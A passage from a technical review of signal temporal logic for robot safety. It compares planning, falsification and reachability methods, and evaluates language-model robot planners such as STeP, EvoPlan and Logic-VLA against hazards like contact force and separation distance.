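| Collect keys before passing doors | 8.5 | 8.8 | Over 7,500 | 1,392 |

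Faster computers and solvers will have shortened these times since 2022, but how fast the times grow with the number of steps matters more. Doubling the number of steps made the first task more than a thousand times slower with the older encoding and about 23 times slower with the newer one. The steps are also coarse. Each lasts a second in the model, and the robot can move at up to 1 m/s, so it may travel a metre between the moments that the formula constrains. Covering the same 50 seconds at ten samples a second would take 500 steps.

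In return, the method is sound and complete. Any trajectory it returns satisfies the formula, and if such a trajectory exists, the method will find one given enough time. If it reports that there is no solution, that is therefore proven, at least for the model. Kurtz and Lin restrict that model to robots whose next state is a linear function of their current state and command. A slow-moving wheeled base may come close to this, but an arm with several rotating joints does not.

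### Gradient and sampling methods

For such arms, engineers often use gradient methods, which start with a trajectory and change it in small steps that increase its robustness. These methods can handle long plans, but they aren't complete, because they can get stuck on a poor trajectory even when a good one exists.

Suppose the arm has to reach bench A, 2 m away, or bench B, 5 m away in the opposite direction. A locked gate stands 1 m in front of A, but the way to B is clear. The robustness of "eventually at A or B" is the larger of the two margins, which start at −2 and −5. Moving towards A raises the robustness to −1, where the gate stops the arm. The gradient method stops there too, because every small step towards B lowers the robustness, which will not improve on −1 until the arm is within 1 m of B.

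Ahmad combines averaged robustness with a search that grows a tree of random motions. He proves that the search is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues. In one task, a simulated wheeled robot had to visit two regions and avoid an obstacle. The search found no valid path when guided by ordinary robustness, but found paths with scores of about 0.95 out of 1 when guided by the averaged version. However, a complete method could prove that a task is impossible, which can't be concluded from this search finding nothing after an hour.

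### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the reverse of planning, since the software searches for behaviour that breaks the rule. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a falsifier receives a simulator and an STL formula, and must find a starting condition and an input that produce a trace violating the formula. Most falsifiers treat this as an optimisation problem and try to push the robustness score below zero. The score can change abruptly and have many local minima, so they commonly use heuristic searches that do not need gradients.

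Suppose the mobile arm must stop within 0.28 m of a stop signal. Its speed may be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.0 m/s, its reaction time from 0.08 to 0.12 s, and its braking from 3.0 to 3.6 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

In the worst case this is 0.12 + 0.167, or about 0.287 m, so the arm can break the rule, but only when it is fast, slow to react and weak at braking all at once. If the three values vary evenly and independently, about one combination in 1,200 breaks the rule, and a test of 500 random combinations would miss the problem about two times in three. A search guided by robustness is more likely to find it because the margin shrinks as the values get closer to a violation.

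Anyone can easily confirm a violation by running the simulator again with the same input. In the falsification category of the annual ARCH competition for verification software, teams submit the inputs they found and an organiser checks each one this way (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). A failed search does not prove that no violation exists, and even Huck and colleagues' guided search for dangerous movements occasionally missed a planted flaw.

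### Bounding everything that can happen

Reachability tools can prove that a model contains no violation. They calculate a set that includes every state the model can reach, and usually some that it can't. If the whole set is safe, so is every behaviour of the model. If the set overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the model can't reach.

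Suppose the arm's limit is 0.30 m instead of 0.28 m. The arm always meets it, but a tool has to prove this. A crude tool might divide the braking into steps of 0.1 s and assume that the arm keeps the highest speed of each step until the step ends. It would calculate a stopping distance of up to 0.333 m and fail to prove the rule. With steps of 0.01 s, the same method gives 0.292 m and succeeds, but needs ten times as many steps.

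Yu and colleagues use reachability tools to check STL formulas. Their software requires a margin ε for every basic statement, negates the resulting formula, and turns it into a hybrid automaton that runs alongside a model of the system. If a reachability tool shows that the combined machine cannot reach a goal state within a fixed time, every behaviour of the model has a robustness of at least ε for that long. The method is compatible with the undecidability result because the time is fixed and the tool can stop without an answer on difficult cases. In tests on systems with linear and nonlinear dynamics, four existing tools ran much faster with this method than the previous best software.

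The number of dimensions is the main obstacle for some other kinds of reachability analysis. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis usually stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 50 points per dimension, an object with one position and one speed needs 2,500 points. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions and would need about 6 × 10²³. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) note that researchers therefore use learned approximations, which may wrongly classify unsafe states as safe. They propose a further check that gives a probability of safety.

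Conformal prediction also gives a probability, and it needs only test data. Suppose an engineer compares predicted and measured forces in 99 trial handovers and sorts the amounts by which the prediction was too low. If the 95th smallest is 60 N, the force in the next handover will exceed its prediction by at most 60 N with probability at least 95%. A predicted force of 150 N therefore gives a bound of 210 N.

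The bound assumes that the next handover resembles the trials, and it averages over all handovers, so it could fail for most left-handed workers and still be right 95% of the time overall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set may fall far short of covering everything that can happen. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 trials. This is fewer than the 30,000 calculated earlier for the same target because the conformal guarantee also averages over lucky and unlucky sets of trials.

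### What a verdict on a predicted trace is worth

A checker that runs before the robot moves can check only a predicted trace. *Robot-GST* (2026), for example, reconstructs the real scene in a simulator, tries each candidate movement there, and lets the robot carry out only those that avoid collisions and achieve the goal. The verdict is certain for the simulated movement but applies to the real one only if the two are close enough.

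The robustness is the allowance for error, and *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a bounded error in the signals changes the robustness by a bounded amount. For the separation rule, d ≥ 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v², an error in v changes the required distance by at most 0.88 times the error at speeds up to 1.0 m/s. If the prediction is wrong by at most 0.05 m in distance and 0.05 m/s in speed, the robustness changes by at most 0.05 + 0.044 = 0.094 m. The four-sample approach that satisfied this rule with 0.22 m to spare would therefore still satisfy it at those four moments.

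A planner can also build the allowance into the rule. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that calculates a tube around the planned path, wide enough to contain the real path with a chosen probability. The method enlarges every obstacle by the tube's radius and shrinks every goal by the same amount. If the planned path satisfies the tightened rule, every path inside the tube satisfies the original one.

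Engineers need evidence for these error bounds. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2026) requires that measurements of the real system lie within the set of outputs the model predicts. The model of the braking arm predicts stopping distances between 0.18 and 0.29 m. If an engineer measures 0.31 m on a dusty floor, the model is wrong, and so is any proof that relies on it to show that the arm stops within 0.30 m. The engineer has to widen the model's ranges and repeat the proof. Measurements that all fall inside the range are encouraging, but they cover only the conditions tested.

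As with the speed rule, a verdict based on samples needs a margin for movement between them. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) builds this margin into the map. The method expands forbidden zones on every side by the robot's highest speed multiplied by the time between samples, and shrinks zones that the robot must stay inside by the same amount. At 1 m/s and 0.1 s, the margin is 0.1 m.

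That margin is enough for walls and benches, but a limit on distance to a person needs a margin of 0.26 m, because the person walks too. Sampling ten times as often cuts these margins to a tenth. Trace checking then takes only ten times as much work, but a mixed-integer planner might become unusable. Some planners, such as the one in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), try to satisfy the formula at every moment instead of only at the samples.

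Contact force is much harder to predict than position, because a position error of a millimetre can decide whether an arm touches a hand at all. By the collision formula in ISO/TS 15066, the 24 kg arm that Svarny and colleagues used would hit a free hand at 0.42 m/s with about 87 N, well within the 280 N limit. If the hand is resting against the bench and can't recoil, the force is about 400 N, far above the limit. The plan has no information about where the worker's hand will be.

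A more detailed simulation would not remove this uncertainty about the hand, so a small predicted margin on force is nearly useless. A cautious engineer would treat every hand as trapped or limit the force in hardware.

A real robot's sensors are noisy and can fail, which can also make checks during the motion less reliable. Huang and colleagues say that anyone who moves SafeManip from the simulator to hardware must measure how much less reliable the checker becomes.

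An error bound on a worker's position is useless if the software hasn't detected the worker. DeCastro and colleagues give the example of a robot that must avoid a door whenever it is closed. If the door closes when the robot is already too near to stop, no controller can obey the rule. Their software can identify this problem and propose an extra assumption, such as that the door never closes while the robot is within a metre of it. An engineer can program an automatic door to behave that way, but has no such control over whether a worker steps out from behind a rack.

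The robot can, however, repeat the check as new sensor readings arrive. Checking two seconds of predicted motion, at 20 samples a second, against a formula with 50 parts requires about 2,000 values, few enough to recalculate at every sample. A repeated check can protect the worker only if it finds a violation while the arm still has time to stop. Stopping from 1.0 m/s takes 0.4 s.

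## Language-model planners that use signal temporal logic

Researchers have built several planners in which a language model and STL share the work of moving a robot. Their success rates come from different tasks and are a poor guide to how safe a robot would be beside a worker. Five questions are more useful for comparing them:

- Who or what writes the formula?
- Which signals does it refer to?
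- Does the software check a predicted trace, a measured one or both?
- What happens when the trace violates the formula?
- Does any formula limit contact force?

The last question has a short answer, because none of the papers describes a formula that limits contact force.

### Formulas about places and deadlines

*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic design. GPT-4 translates an instruction into STL, and an optimiser computes a path that satisfies the formula. GPT-4 then reads a summary of the path and revises the formula if the path doesn't match the instruction. The formulas state only which rooms a robot must enter or avoid, and when. *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write formulas about which boxes in space a simulated drone must be inside or outside. The limits on speed and acceleration are in the optimiser instead of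 the formula. The drone reached its goal without a collision in all 100 runs, 50 on each of two tasks. When GPT-4o wrote the path itself, the drone reached the goal in 51% of runs on one task and 4% on the other.

AutoTAMP's results also show how much a deadline can matter. In 200 test cases in a simulated house, a baseline planner in which GPT-4 chose the sequence of rooms succeeded 92% of the time without a hard deadline but only 49% of the time with one. AutoTAMP succeeded about 82% of the time in both tests. Both planners used the same optimiser to compute the motion, but the baseline gave it one room at a time, whereas AutoTAMP gave it the whole task, so the optimiser could look for a faster order.

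*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) checks the language model's work at three stages, all in a simulated two-dimensional world. The model first lists the points to visit, and software checks the list against the formula with its time limits removed. The model then gives each point a time, and software checks the timed list against the complete formula. Finally, the model writes a controller, a Python program that steers the robot, and software simulates the resulting motion. If the robustness is negative at any stage, the model tries again.

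| Planner, both with GPT-4o | House | Key-and-door puzzle | Obstacles and charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| T³ Planner | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| AutoTAMP | 57% | 61% | 50% |

This comparison favours T³ Planner, which received formulas that people had checked, while AutoTAMP had to generate its own. Li and Zhao trace most of AutoTAMP's failures to translation errors, so the gap is partly due to T³ Planner starting with a correct formula.

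The formula also helped the language model plan. Li and Zhao removed it from GPT-4o's prompt and tested the first stage again. The success rate fell only slightly in two of the scenarios, but it fell from 96% to 22% in the puzzle, where the robot has to collect the right key before each door. The formula makes that required order explicit.

### STeP: a formula that also guides the arm

The planners above finish their formal checks before the robot moves. Torshizi and colleagues' system, STeP, also uses STL while a robot arm is moving. A vision-language model takes the instruction and images of the scene as input and writes one formula for the whole task. It must build the formula from a fixed library of basic statements, such as "grasped" or "over the goal", and fill in the objects and numbers.

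The formula combines rules that must hold throughout, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, with goals that have time windows, such as grasping a bowl within a given period. Software splits the formula into one subtask per goal and attaches every permanent rule to each subtask. The obstacle rule therefore stays in force while the arm opens a drawer, picks something up and puts it inside. A fixed table links each goal to a skill, so "grasped" always calls the skill for picking up.

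A controller carries out each subtask by model predictive control. Ten times a second, it optimises a movement over the next 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, executes only the first step, and starts again. In simplified form, it looks for the movement with the lowest cost:

cost = distance from a planned path + effort − λ × robustness

The constant λ sets the weight of robustness in the sum. Because robustness is only one term, the controller may break a rule if obeying it would increase the total. Suppose λ is 10 and a movement breaks a speed limit by 0.05 m/s. Slowing down to exactly the limit would lower the last term by 0.5, but if it raised the other two by 0.6, the controller would choose the faster movement. VernaCopter's optimiser avoids this by accepting only paths whose robustness is at least zero.

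STeP also has a monitor that computes robustness during the motion. If the robustness of a safety rule falls below a threshold, or the arm doesn't achieve a goal within its time window, the vision-language model receives the rule, the time of the violation and the margin, and has to replan.

Torshizi and colleagues tested STeP on 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, such as staying out of a region, doing things in order, or waiting for a set time. One baseline was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, meaning a neural network that turns images and an instruction directly into movements. The other baseline used STeP's vision-language model, library and controller, but had the model write a cost function for the controller instead of an STL formula. The table shows safe success, meaning the robot finished the task and met every requirement.

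| Kind of requirement | Tasks | SmolVLA | Cost function | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23 | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Logical | 8 | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Timed | 11 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Combined | 7 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| All | 49 | 14% | 20% | 80% |

STeP broke at least one requirement in 20% of cases, compared with 53% for SmolVLA and 55% for the cost-function version. The paper's introduction gives 66% for SmolVLA, but 53% matches the results for the four kinds of task.

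These differences are large, but not all of them concern safety. Even if we ignore the extra requirements, the cost-function version finished only 26% of the spatial tasks and 8% of the timed ones, while STeP finished 87% and 82%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the baseline failing the tasks themselves. STeP also gets exact object positions from the simulator, while SmolVLA works from camera images. On the ordinary version of the same benchmark, which has no extra requirements, SmolVLA did slightly better than STeP (87% against 82%).

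### Deadlines beyond 1.6 seconds

STeP handles distant deadlines mainly by scheduling. The vision-language model gives each subtask a time window, but a deadline has little effect on the controller until it falls within the 1.6-second lookahead. Torshizi and colleagues note that the controller can wait if it is early but is less able to catch up if it is late.

The kitchen robot has to switch off a hob within 600 seconds, and it needs 55 seconds to return from the pantry and use the switch. The deadline enters the lookahead at 598.4 seconds, almost a minute after the robot should have left the pantry. If something delays the robot there, the monitor detects the failure only once the time window has closed. A shorter time window for the return journey would give an earlier warning, but the vision-language model would have to generate that constraint. The lookahead is much better suited to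 the mobile arm's two-second limit for opening the gripper, because that deadline enters the lookahead 0.4 seconds after the worker's grasp.

The lookahead also has a weakness near people, because the controller predicts only how the arm's joints will move. It assumes everything else stays where it was last observed, including a walking worker. At 1.6 m/s, the worker covers about 2.6 m during the lookahead. A new observation every tenth of a second corrects the worker's position, but the controller still cannot predict where the worker will move next.

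### The fragile-object test

Torshizi and colleagues also compared STeP with the cost-function version on a real UR3e, a small industrial arm. The tasks covered forbidden areas, sorting, sharing a workspace with a person, and handling fragile objects. STeP had a higher safe success rate on all four, with the largest gain, 45 percentage points, on fragile objects.

The fragile-object result is no evidence that STeP could keep a handover below 140 N. The paper describes no force signal in the formulas, no force limit and no force measurement in the trials. The execution log does record the arm's impedances, which describe how stiffly it resists being pushed. A softer arm usually presses less hard, but stiffness alone does not determine the contact force.

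An engineer could add such a rule only if the library had a statement about force and the controller could predict that force. The controller's current model describes how the joints move but not how hard the arm pushes. A force sensor would let the monitor detect excess force, but only after contact had begun.

### EvoPlan: limits learned from demonstrations

A language model that writes a formula may invent the numbers in it. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the numbers from recordings, with one set showing people steering robots along pavements by remote control and another showing cars in traffic.

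The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the software creates bad examples by distorting them, for instance by making a robot go too fast or crowd someone in front of it. A search guided by a language model then looks for a formula that separates the original recordings from the distorted ones. The formula for pavements has 17 rules, including

G(speed ≤ 2.603) ∧ G(clearance ≥ 0.483)

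with speed in m/s and clearance in metres. All 17 are "always" rules without time windows, so LTL with threshold symbols could give the same verdicts on a sampled trace. STL's contribution here is robustness, which EvoPlan uses to choose between actions.

The limits describe what the operators usually did, which may not be safe for another robot. At 2.6 m/s, the mobile arm's separation formula would require about 2.9 m instead of 0.48 m. EvoPlan's formula also requires the time to collision with a pedestrian to be at least 0.42 seconds, but the mobile arm would need about 0.9 seconds to stop from 2.6 m/s.

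The formula was also an imperfect detector of danger. In a separate simulator, it flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and raised false alarms in 22% of 2,599 periods without contact. The distorted examples helped it detect some kinds of bad behaviour but barely affected its numerical limits. The limits moved by a median of 0.6% when Nukapotula and colleagues varied the size of the distortions sixteenfold.

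EvoPlan uses the formula in two ways. The first is as a shield for an existing driving or navigation program. The shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the program's choice would violate the formula and a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces that choice with the action that has the highest robustness. The replacement may still violate the formula if no safe action is available.

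In a driving simulator, the shield reduced a vision-language model's collisions from 14 to 4 and its red-light violations from 13 to 3. Completed routes fell from 32 to 30. The weight given to the model's own preference is adjustable, and across the six values tested, collisions ranged from 4 to 9 with no clear trend. The improvement looks real, but the exact number of collisions might differ in a second run.

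A larger test used two navigation networks in simulated buildings, with 1,839 episodes for each. The share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one network and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other. Neither network's success rate changed by much more than a percentage point. The shield received the exact positions of the people, which a real robot would have to estimate.

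### EvoPlan's robot trials

The other use of the formula is to check motion within a complete planner. A language model writes a plan in PDDL, a standard planning language that gives each action's preconditions and effects, and a validator checks that the actions fit together. Navigation software then expands each movement into waypoints, and a second check compares them with the STL formula. If they violate it, the robot keeps the part of the plan that passed and the language model replans the rest. A monitor repeats the check on the measured trace as the robot moves.

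Nukapotula and colleagues ran five missions with a simulated Jackal, the kind of wheeled robot used in the RoboGuard trials, among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians.

| Mission | Closest measured approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 m | No |
| 2 | 0.40 m | No |
| 3 | 0.90 m | No |
| 4 | 0.05 m | Yes |
| 5 | 0.37 m | No |

The robot covered every planned route, but in three of the five missions it came closer to people than the 0.48 m the formula requires. A waypoint that is far enough from everyone when the software checks it can be too close by the time the robot arrives. In the fourth mission, a dense group kept the robot from finding an acceptable new route in the time allowed for replanning. In a separate series of tests, the robot kept about 1 m away from 10 pedestrians and had no collisions, but with 50 pedestrians it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

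The trials with a real Jackal took place in an office. In two runs it searched for a backpack, and in four a person stepped into its path. A simple monitor with a fixed limit of 1.00 m, not the learned formula, triggered the replanning in these runs, so they show that the robot can change its plan but do not test the STL limits.

After a violation, the robot sent a new request to its navigation software in a median of 0.22 seconds, while the language model took a median of 18 seconds to repair a plan. Only the new request is fast enough to help somebody who has just stepped out. In the closest encounter, the robot did not touch the person, but the measured clearance was 2.5 cm, which is 0.975 m below the limit.

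### Logic-VLA: a policy trained on formulas

The systems above keep the formula outside the program that moves the robot. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead train the program to follow formulas. They taught a vision-language-action model to fly a simulated quadcopter through warehouses. The model receives camera images, an instruction in everyday language, and an STL formula about the drone's position. For example, the formula might require the drone to stay above a given height for part of the flight.

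During training, the model first imitated flights that satisfied their formulas. It then learned from pairs of flights on the same task to prefer the one that satisfied the formula over the one that violated it. Software generated the formulas from templates and used robustness to sort the flights.

| Formulas in the test | Satisfied before training on formulas | Satisfied by Logic-VLA | Lowest robustness with Logic-VLA |
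|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | −1.62 |
| New numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | −3.79 |
| New structures | 56.8% | 82.0% | −2.46 |

The model's success at the instructed task fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Rewarding high robustness alone worked much less well. One version reached 78.8% satisfaction on the training formulas, but task success fell to 45.0% because the drone moved much farther from its normal behaviour than the formulas required.

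This training does not guarantee that any particular flight will satisfy its formula. Between 18% and 25% of the flights violated theirs, some by a wide margin, and nothing in the system checks the trace or stops the drone. The model also carries out 40 actions, over four seconds, before it takes a new observation. The worker from the mobile-arm example could walk 6.4 m in that time.

Such a policy could still be useful behind a separate shield, since a robot that usually satisfies the formula would need correction less often. The safety case would then depend on the shield, which would have to work even if the policy ignored the formula.

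*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) goes further by replacing the instruction with a temporal-logic formula. The formulas have time intervals but refer to discrete conditions, such as a closed drawer or a cup on a tray. In simulation, the model completed all five tasks in a chain 62.3% of the time, 8.1 percentage points more often than a version of Logic-VLA adapted to the same tasks. The formulas specify tasks rather than safety limits, so these scores do not measure safety.

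### Answers to the five questions

| System | Who writes the formula | Signals | Trace checked | After a violation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTAMP | GPT-4 | Which room the robot is in | Planned path | GPT-4 may revise the formula | No |
| VernaCopter | GPT-4o | Drone's position | Planned path | GPT-4o may revise the formula | No |
| T³ Planner | A language model, with human checking | Robot's position | Planned waypoints and simulated motion | The language model tries again | No |
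| STeP | A vision-language model, from a fixed library | Positions, grasps and other relations between objects | 1.6 s of predicted motion, and the motion so far | The vision-language model replans | No force signal described |
| EvoPlan | A search over demonstrations | Speed, acceleration, clearance, time to collision and others | Predicted and measured motion | The shield replaces the action, or the planner replans | No |
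| Logic-VLA | Templates in the tests | Drone's position | None during flight | Nothing | No |

EvoPlan's signals most closely match the mobile arm's list of hazards, and STeP makes the most use of timing. A robot that works beside people needs both, and someone must take responsibility for the numbers in its specifications.

In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model watches demonstrations and writes formulas with the numbers left blank. One formula for pushing a cube requires the gripper to come near the cube within some time and engage it within some further time. Recordings of expert runs then supply the times. The formulas are used to reward a robot during training, where a badly chosen number wastes effort. Used to write a safety rule, the same approach would turn the experts' habits into limits, as it did in EvoPlan.

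In *From Language to Logic*, Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026) have people translate the safety rules into STL by hand. Two of their example rules require a drone to stay at least 2 m from trees and to leave any patch of grass within five seconds of entering it. A vision-language model only identifies the trees and the grass. Software checks each proposed path against the formulas and keeps checking them during the flight. Stricter limits apply when the battery is low. This division of work is sensible for safety rules, but so far the design is theoretical, with an illustrative example.

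### What the comparisons isolate

None of these results shows how much safer a robot becomes when its designers replace LTL with STL, because the published comparisons change things other than the logic. Measuring that effect would require using the same language model, planner and tasks and changing only the logic.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTAMP and a planner that lists rooms | Language model, motion optimiser, tasks | Whether the optimiser receives the whole task |
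| T³ Planner and AutoTAMP | Language model, tasks | Planning method and source of the formula |
| STeP and its cost-function version | Vision-language model, library, controller, tasks | Formula or cost function, the split into subtasks, and the feedback |
| EvoPlan with and without its shield | Driver, routes | Whether a shield can replace actions |
| Logic-VLA and its starting policy | Starting network, tasks | The formula as an input, and further training |

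STeP's comparison comes closest to isolating the benefit of a formula, since both versions can use the same quantities, but it doesn't test STL against LTL. A planner that used LTL with threshold symbols and a timer might have done much better than the cost function on the 11 timed tasks. EvoPlan's comparison isolates the effect of the shield well, but a shield with a plain minimum distance might have prevented many of the same collisions.

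Liu and colleagues found that a formula can be a worse input than a sentence. With the same original vision-language network, replacing the instruction with a formula lowered the five-task success rate from 48.6% to 30.8%. The network had been trained on a great deal of language and hardly any logic. Formulas outperformed sentences only after further training on robot data, and this comparison is imperfect because the formulas stated details that the instructions sometimes left out.

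In a related test in Logic-VLA, Wang and colleagues gave one version of the model the formula as text and another version the formula as a graph of its operators and numbers. The graph raised satisfaction from 66.5% to 82.0% on formulas seen in training, but only from 70.1% to 74.8% on formulas with new numbers. Both versions used the same logic, so the difference came entirely from the input format.

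No published study appears to have compared LTL with STL in a language-model planner while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison is in SENTINEL, where Zhan and colleagues used the same software to check the same safety constraints in LTL and in CTL, a branching logic evaluated on a merged tree of runs. CTL was faster, and its advantage grew with the number of runs, because the software didn't have to recheck shared states for each run. The comparison measured computing time and did not include real-valued signals or STL.

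Such a study would have to separate the effect of STL's true-or-false verdicts from the effect of its robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. With threshold symbols and timers, LTL should give the same verdicts as STL, so any remaining benefit would have to come from robustness, either because it helps the controller choose a movement or because it helps the language model repair a plan.

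In one test of STeP's plan repair, a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer that the arm had to close. The log showed that the robustness had stopped rising while the drawer was still open, from which the vision-language model could infer that something was in the way. With up to three chances to replan, STeP succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log. But the log also held images and the robot's joint positions, so the gain may not have come from the robustness values. A cleaner test would keep the images and joint positions in every trial's log but replace the robustness values with "satisfied" or "violated" in half of the trials.

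## Dividing the hazards between plan check, motion check and hardware limits

A robot's designers do not have to use one logic for all eight hazards. The checks need different data, which become available at different times. The language model supplies the command names before the mobile arm moves, and the motion software supplies a path slightly later. The force on a worker's hand cannot be measured until contact.

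For each hazard, the designers can follow four steps:

1. Apply the same-word test, and keep only the checks that can distinguish a safe execution from an unsafe one.
2. Discard any check that gets its data too late to prevent the harm.
3. Choose the cheapest check that remains, which is usually the earliest, because rejecting a plan costs less than stopping a moving arm.
4. List what that check takes for granted, and make a lower layer or a sensor responsible for each item.

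For contact force, the first step rules out the plan check, because a gentle and a violent handover have the same command name. The second step rules out most motion checks. ISO/TS 15066 gives the stiffness of a hand as 75 N per millimetre of compression, so if an arm presses a trapped hand against the bench at 0.25 m/s, the force reaches 140 N in about 7.5 ms. A monitor that samples 20 times a second may take no reading in that time. A controller that runs 500 times a second takes about three, enough to detect the contact but hardly enough to stop the arm.

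The arm therefore also needs a limit that applies before contact, such as a cap on speed or joint torque. The cap should be safety-rated, meaning engineers have designed and assessed it to keep working or stop the robot if a component fails. Some safety-rated devices need no formula. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that factories usually surround a robot with a light curtain, which stops it when somebody crosses the beam. A mobile arm would need a scanner that travels with it.

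| Hazard | Main check | Data needed | Support from other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | LTL on the plan | Command names | An interlock prevents a handover while the screwdriver is turning |
| Forbidden place | LTL on the plan | Destinations | The navigation map treats the paint store as a solid wall |
| Excess force | Fast force controller and a safety-rated cap on speed and torque | Force or torque readings, hundreds of times a second | The plan check allows only gentle_handover(part) |
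| Excess speed near a person | STL on predicted and measured motion | Distance and speed | A scanner triggers a safety-rated speed limit |
| Too small a distance | STL on predicted and measured motion | Distance, speed and braking data | A safety-rated stop |
| Missed deadline | MTL on measured events | Times of grasp and release | A timer opens the gripper after 1.5 s |
| Accumulated exposure | LTL on the plan, with a threshold symbol | A running total and the length of the next session | A timer ends the session when the total reaches 30 minutes |
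| Spill or tipping | STL on predicted motion | The load's acceleration | The controller limits acceleration except in an emergency stop |

The timer in the deadline row is necessary because an MTL monitor detects the violation only after two seconds, when the worker is already pulling against the gripper. For speed and distance, the motion check uses both predicted and measured values, as in EvoPlan.

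*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to write safer plans, using four kinds of rule that suit a plan check. Each rule requires a plan to put one event before another, stop at a safe intermediate state, avoid a faulty or reserved resource, or include an inspection.

### Contracts between layers

A plan check that accepts gentle_handover(part) relies on the controller to keep the handover gentle. A contract between the layers specifies what the controller guarantees, the conditions under which the guarantee holds, and what the robot does if a condition fails.

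For the mobile arm, the contract might guarantee that the arm moves at no more than 0.13 m/s during a handover and presses on a hand with at most 140 N. If the arm's moving links weigh 24 kg and the part weighs 2 kg, the collision formula predicts 133 N on a trapped hand at that speed, which the engineer still has to confirm by measurement. For the drive to the worker, the contract guarantees a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking of at least 3.3 m/s², the values used in the arm's separation formula.

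| Condition | How the robot checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The part weighs at most 2 kg | Parts list before the plan runs, wrist sensor after the pick | Leave the part on the bench |
| The screwdriver has stopped and a cover hides its tip | Speed sensor and a switch in the cover | Refuse the handover |
| The floor is dry | Wheel-slip measurement | Drive at 0.25 m/s |
| The sensors can detect the worker | Self-test and a check for blocked views | Stop |

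The screwdriver's cover is on the list because a force limit does not limit pressure.

### A heavier part

Suppose somebody adds a 12 kg casting to the parts bin and the contract has no weight condition. With the casting held out in front, the robot would tip over if it braked at 3.3 m/s², so it can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The plan is still

goto(bench), pick(part), switch_off(tool), goto(worker), gentle_handover(part)

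The word is the same as before, so the LTL check passes. The STL check also passes if its formula still contains the old braking figure. At 1.0 m/s, that formula requires 1.09 m between the arm and the worker, but the arm now needs 1.30 m.

If the worker walks towards the arm from 1.09 m away and the 0.2 m allowance for reach and sensor error is used up, the arm is still moving at 0.30 m/s when they meet. With the lighter part, it would just have stopped. The guarantee on force also fails, because at 0.13 m/s the predicted force on a trapped hand rises from 133 N to 174 N.

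A richer logic would not have prevented this, because the STL formula referred to the right quantities but contained an outdated constant. One remedy is to recalculate the separation formula for the casting:

S = 0.36 + 0.74v + 0.2v²

At 0.8 m/s this gives 1.08 m, so a lower top speed would restore the old distance for the drive. The handover would still need a lower speed or a ban.

The plan check can enforce the weight condition if the labelling includes a symbol for parts over 2 kg. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in a planning task where a ferry must never be overloaded. Such a rule can be checked before the robot moves because the load is known in advance. The wrist sensor is still needed in case the parts list is wrong.

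Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact. They also describe how a symbol such as "reachable" can leave out nearby clutter. The planner may then repeatedly propose a plan that the motion software rejects, so the robot never starts. Failing to start is usually harmless, but it can be dangerous if the robot's task is to switch off a hob.

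Layers can also run at very different speeds. One system in the survey plans once or twice a second but corrects its movements during contact more than 20 times a second. If a part jammed and the robot had to wait for its planner, it would keep pushing in the meantime.

Kim and colleagues divide safety evidence into formal, statistical and empirical kinds. A contract should record which kind supports each guarantee. For the mobile arm, an automaton can prove that the commands are in the right order, while a bound on force might rest on 99 trial handovers. A successful demonstration supports a claim only about the conditions in which it took place.

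### Keeping a distance with a control barrier function

A motion check that rejects a movement still leaves the arm needing another one. A control barrier function lets the controller correct the command instead. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more when the robot is in a safe state and negative otherwise. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m from the worker, h = d − 0.5. The controller may use only commands for which

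dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If h starts at h₀, it can never be less than h₀e^(−γt), which is always positive.

If the arm approaches at speed v and the worker at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w. The inequality becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.5) − w

If γ = 2 per second and the worker is standing still, the arm may approach at 1.0 m/s when it is 1.0 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.75 m away. It must stop at 0.5 m. A larger γ would let it brake later.

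In STL, the same limit is written G(d ≥ 0.5), which a checker evaluates over a whole trace. The barrier inequality uses only the current distance and speeds. If it holds at every moment, the "always" formula holds too.

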